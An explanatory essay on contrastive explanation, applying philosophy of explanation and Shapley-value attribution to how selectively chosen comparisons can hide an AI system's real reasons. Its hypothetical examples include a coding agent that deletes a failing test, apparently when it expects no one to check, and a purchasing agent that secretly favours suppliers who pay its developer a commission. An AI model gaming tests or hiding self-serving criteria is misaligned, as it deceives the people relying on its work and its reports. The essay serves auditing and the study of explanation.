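# Cherry-picked comparisons and the disguising of an AI system's reasons

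## What does it mean to ask why an AI system did one thing rather than another?

An explanation of why an AI system acted as it did usually rests on a comparison. People who ask why a bank's software turned down a loan application, or why a chatbot refused a request, normally have an alternative in mind, such as the loan going through or the chatbot helping somebody else with the same request. Philosophers call these explanations contrastive. They worked out much of the theory between the 1970s and the 1990s, using examples about famines, diseases and bank robbers, and most of it applies fairly easily to AI systems. The theory matters for AI because whoever picks the comparison has a good deal of control over the answer. A person can compare a system's action with a carefully chosen alternative, report truthfully what made the difference, and still leave an audience with a false idea of why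 the system acted.

### One sentence, several questions

The stock example concerns Willie Sutton, who robbed American banks in the 1920s and 1930s. In the version that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used in 1981, a priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is. As the blog Evolving Thoughts, in *50 words for snow 7* (2017), spells it out, the priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed instead of making an honest living, while Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of corner stores. His reply is true. It is even a good answer, to a question the priest did not have in mind. (The exchange probably never happened. Horn (2013), in *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, quotes a note by Garson O'Toole that Sutton denied the remark in a 1976 book.)

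Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, made the same point with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" A speaker who stresses "Adam" is asking why it was Adam and not someone else. A speaker who stresses "apple" is asking why he ate that rather than another fruit in the garden, and one who stresses "eat" is asking why he didn't hand it back to Eve instead. "Because he was hungry" answers the question about eating but not the one about fruit. Van Fraassen called the set of alternatives the contrast class, and the term now covers the whole set of contrasts against which someone makes or tests a claim about reasons. He thought that speakers seldom state the class because the context makes it clear to everyone present. That is often true in conversation, but it is a much less safe assumption when a company publishes an explanation for readers it has never met.

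Another of his examples shows how much an answer can depend on the class. Paresis strikes only people with untreated syphilis, and few of those. If a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has it, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If someone asks the same question about him just after learning that everybody in his country club has a history of untreated syphilis, the question has no answer. Nothing about the man or his illness has changed, and syphilis is still a cause of it, but everyone in the new class, the club's members, shares that cause.

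### What counts as an answer

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton calls the alternative in "why this rather than that?" the foil. For an AI system, the foil is another action it might have taken. Under his Difference Condition, we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening.

He applies it to a case from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains the choice if Oxford didn't invite him. If both universities invited him, the Monash invitation is still one of the causes of his going there, but it doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford. Similarly, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why famine struck India rather than other countries that had the same drought. The government's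 failure to stock food might explain that. Both explanations can be correct, but a government would much prefer to hear the first.

A foil therefore holds fixed whatever the two sides have in common. Lipton counts this as a merit, since "why did this happen?" is often too vague to answer until someone says what to compare it with. He adds that the foil does this even when nobody knows what all the shared features are. So a listener who accepts a foil may be setting aside causes without knowing they exist.

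He also accepts some claims that he would otherwise have questioned. Lipton gave the example of going to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* because he prefers contemporary plays, which doesn't explain why he went out at all. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, attributes this to the foil, which allows the explainer to take it as given that he was going to one play or the other. A man who hates the theatre, and hates old plays most of all, could truthfully cite the same preference, but his friends still wouldn't know why he went. Sutton's reply also depends on the foil, because a choice between robbing banks and robbing corner stores takes it as given that he will rob one or the other.

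Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, argues that Lipton's rule doesn't hold in general. He grants that it suits a pair of patients with separate medical histories, one of whom had syphilis. But a coin's heavy bias towards heads explains why it landed heads rather than tails, even though a single toss of one coin involves no second history in which something is missing. Sutton's preference for robbing a bank rather than a candy store works the same way, since one belief about where the money is explains both why he robbed the bank and why he didn't rob the candy store. Sober proposes instead that the cited cause must be a cause both of what happened and of the alternative not happening, and must make what happened more probable than the alternative.

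This objection has some force for AI systems, because most questions about them are like the candy-store case, in which one system in one situation could do several things. The Difference Condition still applies to these questions in a looser form. A consideration explains why the system took an action rather than the foil only if it favoured the action over the foil, so a consideration that favoured both equally is not part of the explanation, however much it mattered.

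None of this makes explanation a matter of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes the modest claim that people's interests decide which contrast they ask about from the much stronger claim that interests decide what explains what once the contrast is fixed. The modest claim is enough to make selection possible. (Whether reasons themselves hold only relative to alternatives is a separate dispute.)

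### Reasons that justify and reasons that move

Lipton's examples are about causes of every sort, including droughts, but arguments about AI systems tend to be about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three uses of the word "reason". A normative, or justifying, reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is one for which somebody acts. An explanatory reason helps make sense of what happened, whether or not the person had it in mind.

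Suppose a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One justifying reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity, and an honest minister acts on that reason. A corrupt minister introduces the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The justifying reason is still good, but it did not motivate her. Motivating reasons can also differ from explanatory reasons, as in Shakespeare's Othello. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her infidelity, but she was never unfaithful, so the explanatory reason is his belief that she was.

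In one of the entry's examples, someone vacuums early in the morning. She won't have time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may regard both as reasons for starting early but act on only one. If she tells the neighbour that she had no time later, she cites a reason that she accepts and that does favour starting early, but it may not be the reason she acted on.

An operative reason is a consideration that actually moved the system to act, as opposed to one that would justify the act or one that somebody merely cites for it. This is close to what philosophers call a motivating reason, but people act for reasons by believing things and deliberating about them, and whether any AI system does either is an open question. A definition that assumes less avoids that question. A consideration is operative if the system's behaviour depends on it, meaning that if the consideration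 were removed and everything else stayed the same, the system would act differently, or act that way less often.

This test applies only to considerations that bear on the choice, such as an instruction, a feature of the task or a likely result of acting. Behaviour also depends on the electricity supply, but that isn't a reason for it. The test can also miss a real reason. If either of two considerations would have been enough alone, removing one changes nothing, even if it was the one the system acted on. So a change in behaviour is good evidence that a consideration mattered, but the absence of a change is weaker evidence that it didn't.

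People readily infer beliefs or reasons from the mere fact that a system's output depends on something in its input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a translation program that consistently puts "doctor" into the masculine. A user may conclude that the program believes all doctors are men, though it has no explicit system of beliefs. They also examined models that first highlight some words in a text and then classify the text from those words alone. Anyone shown the highlights will suppose that the meaning of the words determined the classification. Yet a second classifier, given only the positions of the highlights, matched one model's classifications of film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that the model may have relied on the positions. "The model used only these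 words" would be true whether it relied on their meaning or their positions, so a reader could infer the wrong reason from a true statement.

### Another action, or another situation

A claim about an AI system's reasons can contain a comparison in two places. Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to get some software through its automatic tests. The agent deletes a test that keeps failing.

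One might ask why an agent deleted a test rather than repairing the bug. Repairing the bug is a foil, another action the agent could have taken in the same situation. Or one might ask what the agent would have done if it had expected someone to check its work. Engineers can test this by restoring the files and running the agent again with one line added to the instructions, saying that a colleague will read every change. The altered situation is a comparison condition. If the agent now repairs the bug, the deletion depended in part on the absence of that notice. The word "contrast" covers both foils and comparison conditions.

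Gijsbers makes a similar distinction between ordinary uses of "rather than", and complains that other philosophers have blurred it. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away?" concerns two mutually exclusive outcomes of a single case. "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" concerns two cases, and both men could have fallen ill, so a full answer has to explain why Smith did and why Jones didn't. A comparison condition resembles the question about Smith and Jones, except that the second case is a repeat of the first with something changed.

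Lipton remarks that the experiment we would really like to perform compares an instance with itself, Smith ill with Smith well, and that a similar man like Jones is only a stand-in. That comparison is normally impossible with people, but engineers can come much closer to it with software. They can start the same model from the same files as often as they like and change a single sentence. Many models vary their output from run to run, so one rerun proves little. Being able to repeat a run with one change is an advantage over the study of human motives, but engineers still have to decide which sentence to change.

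The choice of what to vary and what to hold fixed can tilt the result as much as the choice of foil. Van Fraassen discusses a fatal car crash that a mechanic blames on the brakes and a town planner on the tall shrubbery at the turning. Each is right that the accident need not have happened, but they name different causes because "What the one varies, the other keeps fixed". Engineers who vary only the difficulty of the bug may well find that the agent deletes tests when bugs are hard. Engineers who keep the bug the same and vary the notice about a colleague may find that it deletes tests when it has no sign that anyone will look. Both findings could be true of the same agent, but they would give very different impressions of it.

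### Laundering a reason

Laundering a reason means presenting a true but selected contrast so that an audience mistakes a harmless consideration for the operative reason. Suppose the company had also told the coding agent to keep its edits small. A customer asks why the agent removed a test, and the developer says it removed that one test rather than the whole test file because it was following the instruction about small edits. This may be true, but the developer leaves out that deleting a test is a much quicker way to get a clean result than finding a bug. That consideration favoured both deletions equally, so Lipton's rule excludes it from the answer, even though it is why the agent didn't fix the bug. The customer comes away thinking the agent is careful about instructions.

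Several parties, including the developer, may be able to choose the comparison. Developers decide which tests to run on their own models and which results to publish. An outside auditor makes its own comparisons, as far as its access allows. The system may also choose when it explains itself. A user who types "why did you delete that test?" names no foil, so the system will supply one in its reply, much as Sutton did for the priest.

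An auditor or a critic can also choose a contrast that makes a harmless system look guilty. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete every test for a feature that the company has retired, and the agent starts with one that is failing. A critic asks why it deleted that test before the others. The true answer is that the test was failing. The agent was deleting tests because the user asked it to, but that request applied equally to all of them, so it doesn't explain the order and the answer leaves it out. Without the request, it sounds as if the agent cheated by deleting a test because it was failing.

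## How can a true comparison hide the reason that moved the system?

Explanations of a real AI system are hard to check because nobody has a complete list of what moved it. An invented system with a simple rule avoids this problem because anyone can compare each explanation with the rule.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to choose a parts supplier and place the order. The agent gives suppliers more points for lower prices and faster delivery. It also adds 5 points if the supplier pays a commission to the agent's developer, which the company doesn't know about. Five suppliers make offers, and the agent picks the one with the highest total.

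| Supplier | Price | Speed | Commission | Total | Total without commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 11 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| E | 2 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The agent picks A, although C is cheaper and just as fast. Without the commission term in the rule, C would win with 17 points to A's 14. The agent's choice depends on the commission, so the commission is an operative reason.

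Price and speed also contributed to A's win. If the agent ignored speed, A would tie with B at 11 points, and if it ignored price, A would tie with E at 13. So a developer who says that A did well on price and speed is telling the truth. But only removing the commission would give the order outright to another supplier, and the commission is the only consideration that doesn't benefit the company.

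### Margins and decisive considerations

Write S(a) for the total score of supplier a. The margin of the chosen supplier a over a foil q is

M(a, q) = S(a) − S(q).

Because each total is a sum, the margin splits into shares. The share of a consideration r, written m_r(a, q), is the points that a gets for r minus the points that q gets for it. Then r is decisive against q if

M(a, q) > 0 and M(a, q) − m_r(a, q) ≤ 0.

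In words, a was ahead of q, and without r's share it would have been level or behind. These are the shares for A against each of its rivals:

| Foil | Price | Speed | Commission | Margin | Decisive on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Speed |
| C | −3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Commission |
| D | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Nothing |
| E | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Price |

Suppose the company asks why the agent chose A. The developer can truthfully answer that A delivers faster than B, and speed was in fact decisive against B. The developer can also truthfully answer that A is cheaper than E. Of the four foils, the commission was decisive only against C. A developer who wants to hide the commission's role can talk about B and E instead, and could add any number of similar foils without revealing it.

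Decisiveness is a stricter test than Lipton's Difference Condition, at least when that condition is put in the looser form that suits a single system with several options. "A is faster" would satisfy the Difference Condition as an answer to "why A rather than D?", because speed did favour A over D. But A would have beaten D comfortably without its speed advantage.

### Factors that the action and the foil share

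A, B and E all pay the commission, so it adds 5 − 5 = 0 points to A's margin over B or E. If the agent gave 500 points for a commission instead of 5, A's margins over B and E would still be 3 and 4, and speed and price would still be decisive in both comparisons. The developer's two answers would still be true, even though the agent would be choosing almost entirely on commission.

Leaving out shared factors is usually a convenience. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) turns Lipton's condition into formal definitions for AI systems and illustrates it with a program that identifies a picture as a crow. Someone who asks why the program said "crow" rather than "magpie" already knows that the picture shows a bird. Mentioning the beak, feathers and feet doesn't help, because magpies have them too, but mentioning the magpie's white colouring does. Miller argues that the foil, here "magpie",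 shows what the questioner doesn't yet understand, so the explainer can safely leave out the rest.

That argument depends on the questioner choosing the foil and knowing what the two sides have in common. The company doesn't know that A, B and E pay commissions, and if it only asks "why A?", the developer picks the foil. The explanation then leaves out what the company most needs to learn, for the same reason that an explanation about crows leaves out beaks.

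A critic can use the same effect against the agent. If asked only about A and C, the developer has to say that the commission decided the matter and can't cite speed, because both suppliers deliver equally fast. But B and E also pay commission, and A beat them on speed and price, so the critic would be wrong to conclude that the agent takes whichever supplier pays.

### Two factors that each suffice

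A leads D by 8 points, 3 for speed and 5 for the commission. Without the commission's share, A would still lead by 3, and without speed's share, it would lead by 5. The lead disappears only if both are removed, so the two factors are decisive together but not separately, and each masks the other.

An engineer who compares A with D and removes one consideration at a time will find that no single removal changes the agent's preference. The developer could then truthfully report that the agent prefers A to D with or without the commission. Testers have found the same pattern in real language models.

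Miller gives an example in which the masking is easy to follow. A program identifies insects and spiders from pictures, and if a picture has a label, it checks its answer against the label. One picture has no label and shows a spider with only seven legs. The program can't identify the animal, and the check passes because there is no conflict. Changing only the number of legs doesn't make the check fail, since there is still no label to compare the answer with. Adding only a label doesn't either, since the program still has no answer. The check fails only with both changes, so Miller, following a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, treats the seven legs and the missing label as a single joint cause.

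Masking can also shift attention to something harmless in the background. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss a beetle with unusually long wings. Either of two mutations is enough to lengthen the wings, but only at certain temperatures. The temperature is therefore necessary, while neither mutation is, because the other would have had the same effect. They attribute to Lipton the view that this makes the temperature the better explanation, even for somebody who knows which mutation was responsible. That may be reasonable for the beetle, but with an AI system it would mean that two suspicious considerations could each be overlooked because the other was present.

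The obvious remedy is to remove considerations in combination. Three considerations give eight combinations, counting the one in which nothing is removed, but twenty give more than a million. Testers of real systems have to choose which combinations to try, so some selection remains.

### Contrasts that change several things at once

Changing several things at once causes a different problem. Suppose the developer reruns the agent after A's speed drops from 8 points to 7 and A stops paying the commission. A's total falls from 19 to 13, and the agent switches to C, which has 17. The developer reports that when A's deliveries slowed, the agent moved the order to a faster, cheaper supplier.

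The developer's statement is true, but the comparison condition changed two things, and the developer named the one that would not have put A behind C by itself. The slower deliveries alone would have left A on 18, still ahead of C, while the loss of the commission alone would have taken A down to 14.

Miller's formal definition offers some protection against this, because it asks for the largest set of differences that qualify, while Lipton asks only for *a* cause that makes a difference. To explain why Miller's program called an animal a bee rather than a fly, the explainer must mention its four wings (a fly has two) as well as its stinger. By this standard, the developer would have to mention both changes to A's offer, and both speed and the commission when comparing A with D. The standard would not help with B and E, because the commission does not differ between them.

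Compound changes can be accidental. In the coding-agent example, the agent learns from the line about a colleague reading every change that someone may catch it deleting a test and that someone cares about the quality of the work. If the agent then repairs the bug, its developer may prefer to say that it responds well to clear expectations. Engineers could try to separate the two by adding a line about quality that doesn't mention checking, but that line would probably change more than one thing too.

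### When the best foil is missing

The company can protect itself by asking about C if it knows C made an offer. But C may no longer be among the options by the time anyone asks.

The agent may have considered all five offers, and the developer then left C out of the report, so the company sees only A, B, D and E. The developer can even delete the commission term and run the agent on those four offers, which looks like a thorough test. A still wins, with 14 points to 11 each for B and D and 10 for E. "Among these suppliers, A wins even if commissions count for nothing" is true, but it doesn't describe the agent's choice, which also included C.

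Alternatively, C may have been dropped before the agent chose. Then the test does describe the agent's choice, but if an earlier step left C off the list because it paid no commission, the commission still influenced the result. An auditor who examined only the agent would miss that influence.

The auditor could still detect the agent's interest in commissions without C, by withdrawing A's commission and leaving the payments by B and E in place. A then falls to 14 points, and B wins with 16. The developer's test gave a different result because it removed the commission for everyone, including A's closest rivals. Both tests are reasonable readings of "what would the agent have done without the commission?", so somebody still has to choose which comparison to make.

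### Reference groups in numerical attribution

Companies often explain a decision with numbers for how much each input contributed to it. These numbers depend on a reference group, the set of cases against which the method measures each contribution, even though they appear not to depend on any foil.

The most common method uses Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. For an AI model, the inputs are the participants and the output is the proceeds. In the version relevant here, a program starts with the inputs of a reference case, switches them one at a time to those of the case it is explaining, and records how much each switch changes the output. It then averages each input's changes over every order of switching and over all the cases in the reference group.

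If the model's score is a simple weighted sum, the order of switching makes no difference, and the result is short:

Shapley value of an input = weight × (actual value − reference-group mean).

Kumar and colleagues derive this formula for inputs that vary independently of one another. The purchasing agent adds up points, so every weight is 1. These are the attributions for A under three reference groups:

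| Reference group | Price | Speed | Commission | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, C, D and E | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| B and E | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| C and D | −1.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 |

When A is compared with all four rivals, the commission contributes most to its lead. If the comparison includes only B and E, the commission contributes nothing and price contributes most. A critic who chooses C and D instead can attribute A's entire lead to the commission, with price counting against A. The agent and its rule are the same in all three comparisons, and the arithmetic in each row is correct.

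Each row sums to A's total minus the average total of the reference group. If the group contains a single supplier, the attributions are exactly the shares of A's margin over that supplier, so a reference group works like a set of foils averaged together. Averaging can also hide a decisive reason. Against all four rivals, price gets only 0.25, the mean of 0, −3, 0 and 4, which makes it look almost irrelevant even though it was decisive against E.

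In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) made this connection between attributions and contrasts explicit. Several methods then in use were defended on the basis of Shapley values, yet gave different answers for the same model and case. Merrick and Taly traced many of the differences to the reference cases each method used. They proved that an attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against its members, and concluded that every attribution is an answer to a contrastive question, even if nobody asked it. So the references, in their words, "must be consciously chosen by the explainee", meaning the person who wants the explanation. If a student asks why a program gave her essay a B+, the sensible comparison is with essays that got an A−, not with every essay.

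Merrick and Taly examined a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. It had rejected an applicant with a high income. When they compared the applicant with all applicants, credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each had an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the applicant only with those the model had accepted, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These are small, but the applicant's whole score was only 0.28. Anyone who saw only the zeros would have thought these factors played no part. They also found a real case of attributions cancelling out. In a model of bicycle hire, the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution, although it was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. They advised people to look at the spread of attributions before trusting an average.

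Kumar and colleagues accepted the contrastive reading in 2020 but were much less hopeful about it. They took a standard set of Shapley values to explain why a model gave this output rather than the average output. But they pointed out that no possible case may have the average output, so it may not be one that anyone expected. In the purchasing example, the values would explain why A scored 19 rather than 14.75, a score no supplier received. They also doubted that it made sense to summarise all possible contrasts by averaging over them, because people find some contrasts much more meaningful than others.

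Other researchers treated the freedom to choose the reference case as an advantage. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, noted that if the reference case matches the actual case on some input, that input drops out of the explanation. They recommended using this to keep age out of explanations for rejected loan applicants, who can finish high school but can't become younger. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, took a similar proposal further. He described two diabetes patients with identical data but different tastes in food, and chose a reference group to suit each patient. One patient's explanation put body mass index well ahead of blood pressure (95 to 29), and the other's put blood pressure ahead (67 to 43).

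Watson also showed that a better-chosen comparison group can make a suspect factor easier to detect. He trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, with race among its inputs. He then compared high-risk defendants with other young defendants who had a prior offence but a predicted risk in the lower half. With one common way of filling in the inputs, the gap between Black and white defendants in the attribution to race was significantly larger than when he used everyone as the reference.

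These proposals are sensible when the person asking picks the reference group, but a developer answering on that person's behalf can pick it too. The developer can then leave out the commission because they would rather not discuss it, using the same operation that leaves out age because an applicant can't change it.

The way a method fills in missing inputs can also mislead. Some versions draw the missing values only from cases that resemble the actual one on the inputs already in place. Merrick and Taly applied this version to a toy model that recommended men for a removals job and ignored every input except sex. For a man who was good at lifting, it gave sex and lifting ability equal credit, because all the good lifters in the example data were men. Sundararajan and Najmi tested it on a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and it still gave those seven some credit. They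 warned that this error could also lead someone checking a model for fairness to conclude wrongly that it used a forbidden input.

### Recent work on the choice of reference

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed that the choice of reference cases matters, but it hasn't produced a rule for choosing them. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, a study of the most popular software for Shapley values, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) took a simple weighted sum of three inputs and explained one case in several ways. The attributions were −2, 1.5 and 0.5 when the reference cases were spread around zero, but all three were 0 when the reference cases were clustered around the case itself. They argue that the reference distribution is part of what the software estimates, so better estimation won't settle which Shapley values to use.

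*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) likewise notes that changing the reference data can change the explanation of the same output from the same model. How much it changes seems to depend on the explanation method. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) took one case from each of four time-series datasets and varied only the reference set, ten times. Attributions from KernelSHAP, a widely used method, changed the most, while those from the paper's own method stayed fairly stable.

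Researchers have shown that someone can choose reference samples to hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute, and *RelShap* (2026) cites earlier work in which manipulated reference data substantially distorted explanations. *RelShap* also notes that the choice between two reference sets has a negligible effect if both resemble the model's training data. That should help an auditor who can inspect the reference set, but it is less useful to a customer who sees only the resulting figures.

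Even an honest rule for choosing the reference group can hide the system's reason. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) explains unusual readings by comparing them with the most similar cases, so that the comparisons are realistic. That aim is reasonable, but the cases most similar to A by points are B and E, precisely because they pay the commission too. A developer could adopt this rule in good faith and end up with a reference group that makes the commission's contribution zero.

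Standard quality measures may not detect the problem. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared two reference points for models of physical processes. For one sample, the two gave very different attributions, yet the choice of reference point had no meaningful effect on the faithfulness score, which measures how well attributions match the model's behaviour. The paper recommends choosing the reference point case by case.

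It is also unclear how much a more specific reference group helps people. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) gave 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight definitions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they represented a missing input. Over 3,735 case reviews, no definition reliably made their decisions more accurate. The definitions that participants found confusing included one that took its reference cases only from those with a particular output, much as Merrick and Taly had done with accepted loan applications. But the participants hadn't chosen the reference group themselves, so the study doesn't directly test Merrick and Taly's proposal.

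## Is there a right comparison, or does every choice of alternatives serve someone's interest?

Calling a comparison misleading seems to assume that it hid the system's real reason. Some philosophers deny that reasons exist independently of comparisons. They hold that a consideration is only ever a reason for doing one thing rather than another, so asking for the reason without naming an alternative is like asking whether someone is taller without saying than whom. If they are right, the developer who explained the choice of supplier A by comparing it with supplier B can easily defend that explanation. The developer gave a true reason for choosing A over B, a critic can give a different true reason for choosing A over C, and neither has concealed anything, because there is no further fact to conceal.

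Pointing out that the developer had a motive for choosing B doesn't answer this. The critic had a motive for choosing C.

### Reasons for one thing rather than another

Suppose someone with a splitting headache is deciding how to spend the evening. The headache is a reason to read rather than go clubbing, but not a reason to read rather than knit, since both are quiet. It is harder to say whether the headache is a reason to read, full stop. Contrastivism about reasons is the view that this question is incomplete, because every reason is a reason for an action relative to some set of alternatives.

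The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended the view that reasons are inherently comparative with examples like a friend's birthday, which is a reason to bake a chocolate cake rather than no cake, but not a reason to bake a chocolate cake rather than a lemon one. Justin Snedegar, in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, accepts the conclusion but thinks the argument is too quick. An opponent can read "a reason to do A rather than B" as "a reason to do A, and not a reason to do B". The birthday is a reason to bake either cake and not a reason to bake none, so on this reading both of Sinnott-Armstrong's claims are true even if reasons aren't inherently comparative.

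Snedegar's own argument concerns someone who lives twenty miles from campus and doesn't want to arrive exhausted. The distance is a reason for them to drive rather than cycle, and also a reason to cycle rather than run. On the opponent's reading, the first claim implies that the distance is not a reason to cycle, and the second implies that it is. Contrastivists avoid the contradiction because the two claims concern different sets of alternatives.

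The opponent can still say that the distance favours driving a lot, cycling a little and running hardly at all, and that "rather than" expresses the differences. Snedegar objects that this gives "rather than" a meaning it has nowhere else in English. That seems a weak basis for a conclusion about what reasons are, and he doesn't rely on it entirely. He distinguishes shallow contrastivism, which explains "rather than" claims by facts about how strongly a consideration favours each option, from deep contrastivism, which denies that there are such facts. He prefers the deep view but doesn't try to establish it there.

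The developer's defence needs the deep view, because if there are plain facts about how far each consideration favours each option, a selective report can hide them. Even the position in Snedegar's later book may not be deep enough to help the developer. In *Contrastive Reasons*, a review of the book, Lillehammer (2017) describes that position as deep but also "moderate", because it relies on non-contrastive facts about how well actions promote objectives.

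Suppose, though, that reasons were always relative to a set of alternatives, as the strongest form of contrastivism holds. There would then be a separate fact about reasons for each set. A developer who reported the comparison with B but not the one with C would be withholding one of these facts, and the company could be misled about it as easily as about any other fact. So even on this view a developer could have something to hide, though the view leaves open which of these facts the company ought to hear.

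### From justifying reasons to operative ones

Contrastivists write mainly about justifying reasons. The headache favours reading over clubbing even if the person goes clubbing. Only part of the theory applies to operative reasons.

The relevant part of contrastivism is its observation that one consideration can settle the choice between two options and make no difference between two others. The commission worked that way in the supplier agent's choices. But the agent's rule gave A 5 points for its commission whether A was compared with B, with C or with nothing. The comparisons came afterwards, by subtraction, which is how a shallow contrastivist thinks of reasons generally. Arguments about the English words "rather than" also have little bearing on what a program computes. People could argue for a long time about whether a birthday favours chocolate cake, whereas an engineer can delete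 the commission term and see which supplier the agent picks. The engineer has to choose what to delete, but the agent's rule then determines the result.

A language model may contain nothing like a column of points, and how strongly it leans towards one option may depend on which others it is shown. Snedegar discusses a similar case about human vision. Someone wants to pick the brightest of several colours, and colour A looks brighter than colour B only when colour C is also present. He treats the presence of C as part of the circumstances, not as part of the contrast, so we can keep C present and still ask only about A and B. Likewise, removing an offer from an AI agent's input changes its circumstances and may change what it does, while removing the offer from a report afterwards changes only the comparison. If a system is sensitive to which options it is shown, a full account of what moves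 it will be longer, since it has to cover different sets of options, but the account can still be right or wrong.

### Do separate answers have to agree?

Contrastivism raises a problem that bears directly on selective explanations. If each set of alternatives has its own reasons, the reasons in one set may have nothing to do with those in the next. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, gives the example of someone who wants to get in shape and goes to a café every day for a milkshake. The benefit of exertion is a reason to jog there rather than walk, and to walk rather than drive, so surely it is also a reason to jog rather than drive. Similarly, if high blood pressure is a reason for Bill to order fish when the options are fish, pork and beef, it is still a reason to order fish when the pork runs out. If it is a reason against the beef, it remains one when salad is added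 to the options. Without connections like these, people would have to start deliberating again whenever their options changed.

Snedegar's solution is to tie reasons to objectives, such as the satisfaction of a desire or the realisation of a value. Each objective ranks actions by how well they promote it, and the ranking is the same whichever actions anyone happens to compare. He then defines reasons relative to a set of alternatives Q:

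r is a reason for A out of Q if and only if, for some objective, r explains why A promotes it better than every other alternative in Q does.

r is a reason against A out of Q if and only if, for some objective, r explains why at least one other alternative in Q promotes it better than A does.

The connections follow from the definitions. If jogging ranks above walking and walking above driving under the same objective, then jogging ranks above driving. An option that beats everything else in a set also beats everything else in any smaller set drawn from it. If fish beats beef, adding a salad to the menu doesn't change that.

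The supplier agent has to meet a stricter demand because it adds up points. Recall that m_r(a, b) is the number of points by which a leads b on consideration r. For any three suppliers,

m_r(a, c) = m_r(a, b) + m_r(b, c).

A and C each lead B by 3 points on speed, so A and C must be tied on speed. A developer who has told B that it was 3 points slower than both can't then tell C that it lost on speed. Decisive considerations must be consistent across comparisons too. Price is decisive for C over B and for B over E, so it must also be decisive for C over E. It is, because C leads E by 2 points in total and by 7 on price.

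Checking answers against one another can therefore expose a false one, but it is much less useful for detecting selective comparisons. "A is faster than B" and "A is cheaper than E" both follow from the agent's rule, so comparing them won't reveal the commission. An auditor would also have to ask about C, a question the developer can't answer by citing price or speed. The developer must then cite another factor, refuse to answer, or tell a lie that the earlier answers may contradict.

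A further difficulty is that when an AI system's motives are in dispute, its objectives are what investigators are trying to discover. Snedegar leaves it fairly open what objectives are, and Lillehammer doubts that anyone can settle them without first settling the alternatives and the reasons, which would make the theory circular. A contrived enough objective would also make almost any set of answers consistent. Agreement between answers is better evidence when they cite a few things that other people can measure, such as prices and delivery times.

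### Limits on what counts as relevant

An explainer can choose other parts of a question besides the contrast. Van Fraassen analysed a why-question into a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The topic is the fact to be explained, such as an electrical conductor being warped. The contrast class might be this conductor and others that stayed straight, or the different shapes this one could have had. The relevance relation fixes the kind of answer wanted, such as the events that led to the warping, the standing conditions that allowed it, or the function a warped conductor serves in the power station.

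An answer then has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It commits the speaker to the claims that P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A is relevant in the required way. Van Fraassen judges the quality of the answer separately, by how probable A is, how strongly A favours P over the alternatives, and whether some better answer makes A irrelevant.

His examples show how much the relevance relation matters. A father asks why the porch light is on, and his teenage son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is cheeky if the father wanted to know whether they were expecting visitors, but it could be just what he needs if the two of them are rewiring the house. An AI developer can likewise choose how to interpret a question. When the company asks why the agent chose A, wanting to know what led it to that choice,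 the developer can treat the question as a request for a justification and talk about prompt delivery.

The asker can prevent some of this by saying what sort of reason they want. Van Fraassen imagines that someone asks why he got up at seven. He can answer "Because the milkman's clatter woke me" if the question is about the events that led to it, but if it is about his motive, he would have to say that he had no real reason and got up out of habit. If a company expressly asks an AI system for the reason it acted on, then at least a justification no longer counts as an answer to the company's question.

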